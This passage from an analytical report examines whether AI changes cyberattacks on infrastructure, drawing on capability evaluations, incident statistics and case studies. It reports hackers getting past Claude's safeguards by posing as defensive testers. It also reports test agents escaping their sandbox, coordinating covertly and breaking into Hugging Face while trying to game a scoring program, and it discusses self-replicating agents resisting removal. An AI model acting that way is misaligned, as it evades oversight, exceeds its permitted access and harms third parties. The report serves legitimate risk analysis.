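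BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, makes a more conventional argument that AI could cause infrastructure to collapse. It says infrastructure isn't failing every day because attacking it takes rare expertise and a lot of time. The group behind the industrial malware Triton, for example, needed two years. BlueDot argues that AI is removing both obstacles. It cites an experiment in which language models using the Incalmo framework broke into half of the networks they attacked, each with 25 to 50 computers, in 12 to 70 minutes and for less than a dollar.

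That argument is about speed and scale, and the threshold depends on how quickly defenders can respond. If a power company needs half an hour to decide whether to disconnect a substation, it can manage an attack that takes three hours but not one that takes ten minutes. BlueDot conceded that AI could not yet run a whole operation, although it was discussing models from 2025 or earlier. Its case is weaker on expertise. It says that attackers need to know how to overload a generator or disable a safety valve, but its examples of AI supplying expertise are mostly about finding software flaws, writing malware and deceiving staff.

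| Source | Main meaning of discontinuity | Prediction or reason to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dubber and Lazar | Change in kind, once AI crosses a threshold | Predict the agents, and want plans for a possible catastrophe |
| IAPS | Threshold, then a change of scale | Expects both if trends continue, and wants plans for loss of control |
| Csernatoni and Pawlak | Mostly scale, partly kind | Say the change has begun |
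| Federation of American Scientists | Possible change in kind | Makes no prediction, and wants plans that suit several futures |
| BlueDot | Scale and speed | Warns that attackers are gaining an advantage |

None of the five sources bases its own argument on a break in the capability trend, so evidence that AI is improving steadily does not answer them. The sources are also not independent of one another. Csernatoni and Pawlak's list of what an agent needs to sustain itself closely matches the one IAPS uses, and all five rely on a small number of public experiments and incidents.

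Governments and researchers are also not neatly divided between the two framings now. Britain's planned unit for uncontrolled agents is preparation for a change in the kind of threat, while many of Dubber and Lazar's recommendations are the familiar defences that officials favour.

### The common argument and what would refute it

Nobody on this list makes the whole argument, but together they imply it. AI agents can run entire operations, so the supply of skilled people no longer limits the number of attacks. Some agents will act in ways nobody intended, and agents that copy themselves will be hard to remove. Because essential services depend on each other, the damage will spread. Plans based on past attacks could therefore fail.

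These premises support different conclusions. If agents can do the work of skilled people cheaply, attacks could change in scale even if every agent obeyed its owner. Attacks would change in kind if agents acted without anyone's direction and resisted removal, even if there were very few of them. Dependence between services would make either change worse but would not cause it. Each premise therefore needs its own argument, and a critic would have to refute several of them to dismiss the whole case.

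#### Agents can run whole operations

Dubber and Lazar name an AI tool for each of the first six stages of Lockheed Martin's seven-stage model of an intrusion. Language models can gather information about a target, write phishing emails and help an intruder gain more control over a computer. They admit that autonomous decision-making is still weakest at the last stage, carrying out the mission. They think the remaining work is mainly joining the parts, with one AI module directing the others.

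Their own example suggests that this could be most of the problem. They imagine an agent whose sponsor tells it to disrupt an election. It reads stolen documents, learns that the electoral commission prints its voter rolls a week before polling day, and wipes the database and backups the day before printing. The attack works because the agent noticed that the printing date mattered, and a tool that writes good phishing emails is no evidence that AI can do that.

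An operation with several stages also fails more often than any single stage does. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the operation is the product of the chances of completing each stage. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each of the seven stages will complete about 48 per cent of its operations. If its success rate at the last stage is only 20 per cent, it will complete about 11 per cent.

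As IAPS points out, a low success rate is still useful to attackers if each attempt is cheap, because they can keep trying. If an attempt costs $100 and one in ten works, each success costs $1,000 on average. Repeated attempts suit an attacker searching for flaws in their own copy of some software, where failure has no consequences. They are less useful inside a water utility, where a clumsy attempt may alert the staff.

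The length of attacks is another obstacle. According to industry figures that IAPS collected, intruders take about 48 minutes on average to move from the first compromised computer to a second, and about four days to set off ransomware. Whole campaigns can last for months or years. The premise would be wrong if agents kept improving at short tasks but still failed at operations lasting weeks, especially on networks with human defenders. For infrastructure it could fail sooner, if agents could not work out how a particular plant behaves and attackers still needed an engineer.

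#### Skilled labour stops limiting the number of attacks

A state can train only a limited number of good hackers, and each can watch only a few networks, but anyone with a working AI agent can run a second copy for the price of the computing. Csernatoni and Pawlak give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. About 17,000 people ran 1.5 million agent accounts on it, or nearly 90 each. This shows that one person can run many agents, but not that those agents could do anything difficult, since posting messages is much easier than breaking into a power company.

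Removing one limit also exposes the next. Consider a gang with enough skilled staff for 20 attacks a year, enough computing for 500, and enough ways to launder money for 60. It carries out 20. If agents replace the staff, it can carry out 60, because it can't launder the ransoms from any more. Tripling the number of attacks is serious, but 60 is far below the 500 that the computing would allow.

IAPS expects fear of escalation to keep restraining states, whatever their AI agents can do. The premise is therefore more convincing for criminals, who earn money from each extra attack, than for governments that could already cause more outages than they choose to.

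If agents become both capable and cheap but the number of serious attacks hardly rises over the next few years, skilled labour was probably never the main limit. That test would be slow, and it would depend on accurate counts, which are hard to get because victims don't report every intrusion and governments keep some secret.

#### Some agents act beyond anyone's intent

IAPS describes three ways operators could lose control. An agent might pursue a goal other than the one they gave it, as when an agent meant for a foreign military network spreads to civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. An enemy might hijack the agent. Or several agents might each work as designed but together cause an outage because they act on overlapping networks.

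Older malware has also escaped its makers' control. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, spread to computers in other countries. But it followed fixed instructions, so it could do little to systems it was not written for. To show that AI makes a difference, the researchers have to claim that a stray agent could adapt to whatever it found and choose new targets. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that it could, because developers train agents by rewarding results, and such an agent may use any available route to its goal, including ones its owner would have forbidden.

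The premise does not require an agent to have wishes of its own. If a badly worded instruction leads an agent to break into a water utility's systems, nobody is directing the attack. The Federation of American Scientists says the underlying disagreement is about who counts as an actor. Someone who thinks only people can be actors will see the same incident as an accident or negligence, and will look for the person responsible.

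Evidence that agents usually stop or blunder about harmlessly after leaving their authorised systems would count against this premise. So would evidence that investigators can trace every serious incident to a person who intended it. Tracing an incident to a careless engineer would not count against the premise, because carelessness is one of the ways an uncontrolled agent could get loose.

#### Agents that copy themselves resist removal

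Dubber and Lazar argue, in the abstract of the version they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, that these agents resist containment "in ways no physical system can". An agent might copy itself to computers around the world. It might also split its model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, across different machines. If it kept spare copies of each piece, the network could repair itself when defenders removed some of them. Defenders would have to find every piece to be sure the agent was gone.

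The more copies there are, the less likely defenders are to find them all. If they have a 99 per cent chance of finding any given copy, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding all of 10 copies, but only about a 0.004 per cent chance of finding all of 1,000. A single surviving copy could start the process again.

But this treats every search as independent. If all the copies communicate in the same way, a defender who learns to recognise the traffic may find most of them at once. If the model is split into 20 pieces with no spares, losing any one of them stops the agent. Spares solve that problem but require more machines, which gives someone more chances to notice.

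Dubber and Lazar accept that slow connections between distant machines would limit such an agent, but they consider this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve. They also argue that the heavy traffic need not give the agent away, because criminals have stolen hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time, and because a careful agent could install itself fully only on idle machines with powerful processors. The comparison with data theft is only partly convincing, because a thief moves the data once, while a model split between countries has to exchange data whenever it runs.

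They also point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread worldwide in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt. The worms show that software can be destructive without being intelligent. They are weaker evidence that an AI agent would survive, because each was only a few hundred kilobytes and could run on almost any office computer, whereas an advanced model needs specialised hardware that somebody owns and pays for.

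The premise is easiest to test by looking at that hardware. The premise would fail if the owners of stolen computing soon noticed an agent capable of serious attacks running on it, or if cloud companies could find and shut down the agent's copies within days. It would also matter much less if surviving copies soon became harmless. IAPS thinks older agents might struggle against defenders who had adapted to them and against newer agents.

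#### Linked services fail together

A water utility's pumps need electricity, a power company's engineers need a telephone network, and a hospital needs both water and power, so one failure can cause another. Services that don't depend on each other can also fail together if their software has the same flaw and someone exploits it everywhere at once. An operator can prepare for another service's failure by storing fuel and water, but this doesn't remove a flaw in its own software.

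The Federation of American Scientists draws on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. According to this theory, accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so closely linked that trouble spreads faster than operators can diagnose it. The Federation worries that AI will make infrastructure more like this by connecting systems that used to be separate and leaving people less time to intervene.

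It also presents the opposing theory. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control found that some organisations run dangerous systems safely for long periods. Their staff look for small signs of trouble, learn from near misses and have the authority to stop work. The Federation doubts that these habits will spread easily to AI, which many separate organisations use under competitive pressure. A small water company with two people on shift would also find them hard to adopt.

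The usual precedent is NotPetya, which did not involve AI. It spread well beyond its original target, and BlueDot notes that it stopped the shipping company Maersk for a week and caused more than $10 billion of damage overall. The premise is about infrastructure, so it applies equally to a storm, a human attack or an AI agent, and someone with the incremental view can accept all of it.

The Federation uses the EPA's formula for risk, but warns that its terms, threat, vulnerability and consequence, may not be independent. In its example, poor oversight of a powerful AI system begins as a vulnerability but becomes a threat if people lose control of the system. An analyst who estimated each term separately would miss the connection.

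Operators can test this premise without waiting for an attack by cutting off one service in an exercise and measuring how long the others keep running. The failure stays local if the town's water tanks last until engineers restore the power and the hospital's generators last until the water returns. It spreads if the fuel for those generators arrives by a road that closes when the traffic lights fail.

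## How steady gains in AI capability could overwhelm defenders

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked how well AI models can hack since 2023. Its results help test three of the four meanings of "discontinuous": a break in the trend of AI progress, a threshold that models cross while improving steadily, and a change in the scale of attacks. The evidence is good for thresholds but unsettled for a break in the trend. The number of serious incidents in Britain had not surged by August 2026.

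### How fast AI is improving at hacking

AISI's main measure is the time horizon, which IAPS also used in its forecast. It is the length of task, measured by the time an expert would need, that a model can complete at a given success rate. AISI requires success 80 per cent of the time, rather than half, on self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

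In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives the same figure. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. AISI then tested two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both performed well above either trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

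The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures AI on software engineering.

The jump after February is harder to interpret because the test is almost too easy for the newest models. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the results don't show how much harder the tasks would have to be before it failed. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) to compare old models with new ones. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

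A break in the trend is therefore plausible but unproven, and may remain so until AISI has longer test tasks. Planners can prepare without knowing whether the trend has broken, because even the slower estimates imply rapid change.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Short tasks test individual skills rather than the ability to combine them, which a real intruder needs. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute moved from public hacking puzzles to building its own cyber ranges. The puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and they rarely included the monitoring a defender would use.

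AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in from outside.

Progress on the range was gradual for a long time. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, a model from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish.

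| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Not given | 1 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck, although the later version also completed AISI's industrial control range, which no model had done before.

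Kimi K3 had the lowest score of the models that finished, but its result may matter most for ordinary attackers. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government testers ran it on the range, and that its developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, later released its weights. Anyone with suitable computers can now run the model, and Moonshot cannot cut off a user who misuses it. Anthropic controls access to Mythos Preview, so a criminal gang would first have to get hold of it.

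AISI states its budget in tokens, whose price varies by model. At a hypothetical average price of $2 per million, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost $200. A model that succeeded three times in ten would therefore cost about $670 per complete attack on average, and one that succeeded six times in ten would cost about $330. Twenty hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $2,000. AISI found that models' performance was still improving as the budget reached 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more money could buy a better chance of success without becoming more skilled.

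Some simple arithmetic explains why models went from never finishing to finishing often while their average progress rose by only six steps. Chances multiply across the steps, as they did across the seven stages of an intrusion. For 32 independent steps of equal difficulty, the results are:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

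Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can retry one that fails, so these figures are not estimates for any particular model. But they show how a threshold can appear without a break in the trend. When a model's success rate on each step rises slightly, from 90 to 98 per cent, it goes from almost never finishing the job to finishing it about half the time.

The range has no human defenders and little of the software they use, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. By the same arithmetic, even a small chance of detection at each step would greatly reduce a model's success rate. Suppose a security team had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and removing an intruder at each step. The intruder would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time, so a model that completes the undefended range in six of ten attempts would succeed about 12 per cent of the time.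 If the team's chance were 10 per cent at each step, the model would succeed only about 2 per cent of the time.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The harder test range that AISI used in December 2026 also had no human defenders, so it did not settle that question. A bank can take comfort from this, but a small water company where nobody reads the security alerts at night may be quite similar to the test range.

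### How one model was both "incremental" and an "escalation"

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a director at Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the model. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) described it as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any model AISI had assessed before, and called this "a clear escalation in capability". The government's earlier warning to businesses used stronger wording, calling the model "substantially more capable", IoT Insider reported.

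Both of Black's phrases fit AISI's results. With Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, just over a third, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten. Operators should use the average steps to track AI progress, because they change first, and the complete attacks to judge whether an intruder still needs a skilled hacker.

An official who reports only one of these measures can mislead readers. An operator told that a model is "incrementally" better may see no reason to bring forward next year's security review, while one told of an "escalation" may expect a new method of attack. Black avoided this problem by giving operators specific instructions to assess the risks from the most advanced models now, act on the results, and expect Ofcom to check their progress.

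### Why the reporting cycle matters

Steady improvement can look sudden to someone who checks on it rarely. The NCSC published its last two full assessments of AI and cyberattacks in May 2025 and November 2026, 18 months apart. The rise over any period follows from the doubling time:

Rise = 2^(months between reports ÷ doubling time in months)

The table applies this to a model with a 16-minute horizon:

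| Doubling time | Rise over 3 months | Rise over 18 months | Horizon after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 4.8 times | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 14 times | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 4.2 months | 1.6 times | 19 times | 5 hours 12 minutes |

A planner who relied only on the two assessments would see AI tools jump from handling short chores to handling half a day's work, even though the trend may have been smooth. With quarterly updates, the same planner would see a rise of a third to two-thirds each quarter and could adjust gradually.

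The choice of doubling time matters as much as the gap between reports. A planner who used the published eight-month figure would expect roughly a fivefold rise over 18 months. If 4.7 months was more accurate, the actual rise would be about three times as large as expected. AISI had its faster estimate in February 2026 but published it in May, when the two newer models had already exceeded it.

British operators had other warnings between the NCSC's two assessments, including Black's letter and the NCSC's blog posts and advice. The gap is more worrying for an organisation that changes its plans only when a formal review is due. Even at the slower rate, seven doublings could occur before an American water utility on a five-year cycle had to review its plans again.

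The 14-fold rise in this calculation is in the length of tasks, and does not mean 14 times as many attacks or as much damage. AISI warns that its curve describes the past and is not a forecast. But a plan that relies on an intrusion taking a skilled team a week can go out of date between two reports, even if every forecast of AI progress was right.

### What happens when incidents arrive too fast

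A steady rise in the number of attacks can also cause a sudden failure, because responders can help only so many victims at once. For example, a hypothetical national response team can work on eight incidents at a time, and each takes three weeks. The team can finish about 2.7 incidents a week, so it can keep up with two new ones a week but not with three.

If incidents double to four a week, the backlog grows by about 1.3 a week. After six months, about 35 victims are waiting, and a new victim will wait about 13 weeks before anyone starts work, even if every attack uses a familiar method.

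Delays become serious well before the number of attacks doubles. Attacks come irregularly, so a team with spare capacity on average will still be too busy in some weeks. If they arrive at random and repair times vary widely around three weeks, the standard formula for queues gives these average waits:

| New incidents per week | Share of capacity in use | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | About 4 days |
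| 2.5 | 94% | Nearly 5 weeks |
| 4 | 150% | Grows without limit |

A 25 per cent rise in incidents makes the average wait nine times longer. If a victim loses £100,000 for each day it waits, the average cost of waiting rises from about £375,000 to £3.4 million. The earlier formula for harm treated the average loss as fixed, but here it depends on how many other organisations are also dealing with incidents.

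A real team would respond to a growing queue by turning away minor cases, hiring contractors and finding quicker ways to work. If it halved the time per incident to a week and a half, it could handle four incidents a week as easily as it once handled two. But these remedies take time to arrange, and few contractors will be available if other victims have already hired them.

### What British caseloads show

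The NCSC runs the closest real equivalent to this team and publishes its caseload every year. Its figures for the last few years come from TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns*, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and ITPro:

| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not given | 371 | Not given |
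| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

A nationally significant incident is one that seriously affects a large organisation or local or wider government, or that poses a considerable risk to central government or essential services (Insurance Times, 2025). The number of these incidents more than doubled in 2025, then fell by 61 per cent in 2026. The number of incidents needing support fell by about a fifth, from roughly eight a week to six and a half. Both falls count against the claim that AI has already overwhelmed British responders.

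The fall may have an innocent explanation. The NCSC might have changed how it sorts cases, or more victims might have gone to private firms. The fall could also be real, and the record year an outlier. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, and they count only the cases the NCSC took on. In the same year, its alert service warned 8,500 organisations that someone might have broken into their systems, compared with the 337 that received help.

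The 2026 review year also ended too early to test the strongest warnings. Mythos Preview appeared only in April, with access restricted by its developer, and Richard Horne's warning of an unprecedented rise was about the months after November. If AI changes the scale of attacks on Britain, the caseload for the year to August 2027 should begin to show it.

The more than 200 infrastructure incidents Horne cited in his June lecture almost certainly occurred over twelve months. LBC's *UK infrastructure being targeted by hostile states, GCHQ cyber chief warns* quotes him as saying "between June last year and this May", and RUSI, which hosted the lecture, also gives the year to May. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) instead gives the period as January to May 2026, which could lead readers to think the surge had already begun.

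The difference raises the weekly rate from about four incidents to about nine. At the higher rate, infrastructure alone would have produced more cases each week in those five months than the whole country averaged over the review year. The headline also attributes all 200 incidents to hostile states, although Horne's figure of 75 per cent would make it roughly 150.

The methods seen in attacks are consistent with the caseload. The trade association techUK reports in *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. There is some evidence that AI helps attackers reach more targets. ITPro cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that a group linked to China used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The figure doesn't show how many of the attacks did any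 damage.

### Flaws that many organisations share

A yearly total does not show how incidents are spread over time. If many organisations share a weakness, its discovery exposes them all at once, which can overwhelm responders even if the average number of incidents stays the same.

Suppose that 100 water utilities each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious cyberattack in a year, and that what happens to one has no effect on the others. On average, one utility will suffer such an attack each year, and the chance that ten or more will in the same year is about one in 13 million.

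Now suppose that all 100 use the same remote access software, which is their only weakness. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it and uses the flaw against every utility. The average is still one failure a year, but now all 100 utilities fail together about once a century, and none fail in the years between.

| | Independent risks | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
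| Average failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures in a year | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |

An insurer who looked only at the average loss would see no difference between the two cases, but they would be very different for the response team. The hypothetical team that finishes 2.7 incidents a week could easily handle one failure a year. It would need about 37 weeks to work through 100 that arrived together, which is too long for a town to go without water.

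Past incidents are a poor guide to this kind of risk, because a region with a dangerous shared flaw would usually have a clean record. Most groups of utilities fall between the two extremes. They use several suppliers and install updates at different times, and some have kept the vulnerable equipment off the internet. Even so, shared flaws account for some incidents. Three vulnerabilities were behind 29 of the NCSC's incidents, or about 7 per cent of its caseload, in the year covered by CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* (2025).

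AI could make shared flaws more dangerous by finding ones that people had missed in widely used software, and by helping an attacker use one flaw against hundreds of organisations before they repair it. A large real-world example of AI finding such missed flaws occurred in October 2026.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers, and by common estimates about 70 per cent of websites use it. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, had known since 2024 about a problem in how PHP handles memory, but its developers could find no way to exploit it or fix it. In July 2026 the foundation asked Calif, a Californian security company, to audit the code with OpenAI's tools.

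Calif began on 30 July. By 11 August, one of its researchers had found a way to exploit the old problem, and OpenAI's researchers found it the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Wiz, another security company, independently found a second, related flaw.

One of the two flaws appears when PHP runs out of memory while answering a request, which can leave behind half-finished data that PHP later treats as valid. The other appears when a serious error leaves PHP pointing to memory it has already released for other uses. In both cases, an attacker who controls the contents of that memory may be able to run their own code on the server without a password. Because the flaws are in PHP itself, a website could be vulnerable even if its owner had made no mistakes.

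The repair took 71 days from the discovery on 11 August because it required major changes to PHP's core. The developers planned to release it on 22 October but released it a day early after details leaked. They issued no official fix for version 8.1 or earlier, although the affected versions go back more than a decade.

Attackers began trying to exploit the PHP flaws before most defenders could respond. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon's monitoring system detected attempts before the flaws were announced, and that Amazon didn't know how the attackers had learned of them. The internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and later millions, according to press reports collected in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

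It is less clear how much harm followed. Amazon said attackers were broadly exploiting the flaw. The PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attack, and a Calif researcher thought exploitation did not yet look widespread. These statements partly conflict, and "exploiting" can cover failed attempts as well as successful ones. Millions of attempts are also weak evidence of damage, since one attacker can send the same request to every address on the internet.

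The clearest harm came from precautions. The Vanguard USA, citing a minister's statement to parliament, reports that 32 British government services went offline, mostly so that staff could install the updates safely. The US National Security Agency had advised organisations to take vulnerable systems offline if they could not patch them promptly, and The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026) reports that some did. Although these outages were deliberate, they still disrupted people who needed the services that day.

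The case is strong evidence for a threshold. People had looked at the underlying bug for two years and judged it too difficult to exploit, but a team with AI did it in less than two weeks. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that developers had left the bug alone because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Human skill still mattered, since Calif combined AI with its own expertise, and one of its researchers warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

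This case is weaker evidence that AI has changed the kind of threat. Attackers have exploited memory errors for decades, and the remedy was a software update. The flaws also affected web servers, so a water utility might have lost its customer website while its pumps kept running. An unusual number of organisations had to act on the same day.

### Whether defenders can repair faster

The PHP flaws also show what defenders can gain from AI. The people who used AI to find the flaws were trying to fix them, and Wiz also used AI to test the patches. Cloudflare put protections in place for its customers, including those on free plans, about nine hours before the announcement. If a criminal group had found the flaws first, defenders would have had no patch or warning.

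Software developers are fixing vulnerabilities at a quickly rising rate. Major technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update, and developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand in its core in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Martin adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC planned DROMOS, its search for flaws in government code, as a four-week pilot but extended it to live systems, where it found critical vulnerabilities.

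The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. But the agency says the advantage "is not a given", since defenders have to invest before they benefit from it.

Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told the news agency AFP that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of known flaws, and that nothing suggested the share was rising (Khaleej Times, *'Tech debt coming due'*, 2026). Even if the share holds steady, defenders can face more work as the number of known flaws grows. At 5 per cent, attackers would exploit 50 of 1,000 known flaws but 250 of 5,000, and defenders rarely know in advance which ones.

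Daniel was more worried about speed. It used to take one or two months for somebody to publish a working demonstration of an attack, and another month or two for criminals to add it to their tools. He said this now takes hours or days. What matters to an operator is the gap between the two sides:

Days exposed = days until the operator installs the fix − days until attackers can use the flaw

Suppose an operator used to take 30 days to install a fix, while criminals needed 60 days to exploit the flaw, so the operator was never exposed. AI then cuts the operator's time to 10 days and the criminals' to two. The operator is now exposed for eight days, even though it installs fixes three times faster than before.

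Speed also affects how businesses test patches. Daniel said that most used to test them exhaustively because they tolerated no risk of breaking anything, but that they no longer have time. He compared a 1 per cent risk that a patch breaks something with the risk of an attack that costs $50 million.

Whether an owner should test a patch before installing it depends on what the patch might break. Suppose that waiting two weeks to test it brings a 0.1 per cent chance of that $50 million attack, an expected loss of $50,000. Suppose also that an untested patch has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If failure would only take down a website, at a cost of $2 million, the expected loss is $20,000, and the owner should install the patch immediately. If it could stop a treatment plant, at a cost of $20 million, the expected loss rises to $200,000, and the owner should test first. These figures are invented,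 but they illustrate why a utility might reasonably patch its plant more slowly than its website, even as attackers speed up.

AI could shorten the testing too, and the NCSC expects technology companies to use it to create and check fixes. According to techUK, the NCSC also accepts that finding and manually patching every flaw cannot keep pace with discovery by machines. In the longer term, it proposes designing software so that whole classes of flaw cannot occur. Daniel hopes for a similar result as developers use AI to remove flaws from new software before they release it. Infrastructure operators will be among the last to benefit, because they keep equipment for so long.

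Money and access to tools could narrow the gap between large and small operators. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its security tools for organisations with few resources, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. A tool that lists a small utility's flaws is most useful if somebody has time to fix them. If the utility's website still runs on PHP 8.1, the list would include the two October flaws, and neither has an official patch for that version.

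## Whether autonomous agents are a new kind of attacker

In the PHP case, people decided what to do with the flaws that AI had helped them find. The kind of threat would change if AI agents took over some of those decisions, and they could do so to different degrees. A human attacker might direct an agent throughout, as a tool, or give it a target and leave it alone until it finished. An uncontrolled agent might also attack an organisation that nobody had intended to attack.

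Governments need to tell these cases apart because they do not rely on technical defences alone. They deter attackers by threatening to punish them, which depends on attribution, or working out who was responsible. They look for warning signs, such as a hostile state studying a country's power stations. They also negotiate to end an attack or to agree limits on future ones. A small water company cannot do these things itself, but it benefits when a state that could stop its pumps decides not to risk retaliation.

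### Human attackers who use agents

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News (2025). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as a cybersecurity firm's defensive testing.

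Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and, by Anthropic's estimate, stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret it had stolen.

If people's time were the only limit on the number of attacks, a simple formula would give the effect of automation:

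Attacks per person, compared with before = 1 ÷ share of the work left to people

When AI does 80 per cent of the work, each person can run five times as many attacks. At 90 per cent it is ten times, and at 99 per cent a hundred times, so the last few percentage points add the most. This calculation probably overstates the gain, since the tasks left to people tend to be slow and difficult.

The attacker in this campaign was still a state that wanted information and chose its targets, no matter how many attacks each person could run. The campaign is good evidence of a possible change in scale, but not of a new kind of attacker.

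### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best evidence of attacks that nobody intended comes from tests that AI developers ran on their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden item called a flag. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

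OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a server that supplied them with software. Later that month, some reached the internet through the same server. On 4 July their activity overloaded the server and put it out of service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way online and built a new message board.

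METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

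The agents started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet. They then found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that served Hugging Face's datasets, copied four private code repositories and gained access to limited internal data.

The agents had no grievance against Hugging Face. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and some exercises were impossible because people had built them incorrectly. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the exercises, but they expected the scoring program to check their method as well. (An agent's expectations and beliefs here are those that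 appeared in the reasoning text the model wrote as it worked.) Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for answers. OpenAI's scoring program did not check the agents' method, so the intrusion could not have raised their scores.

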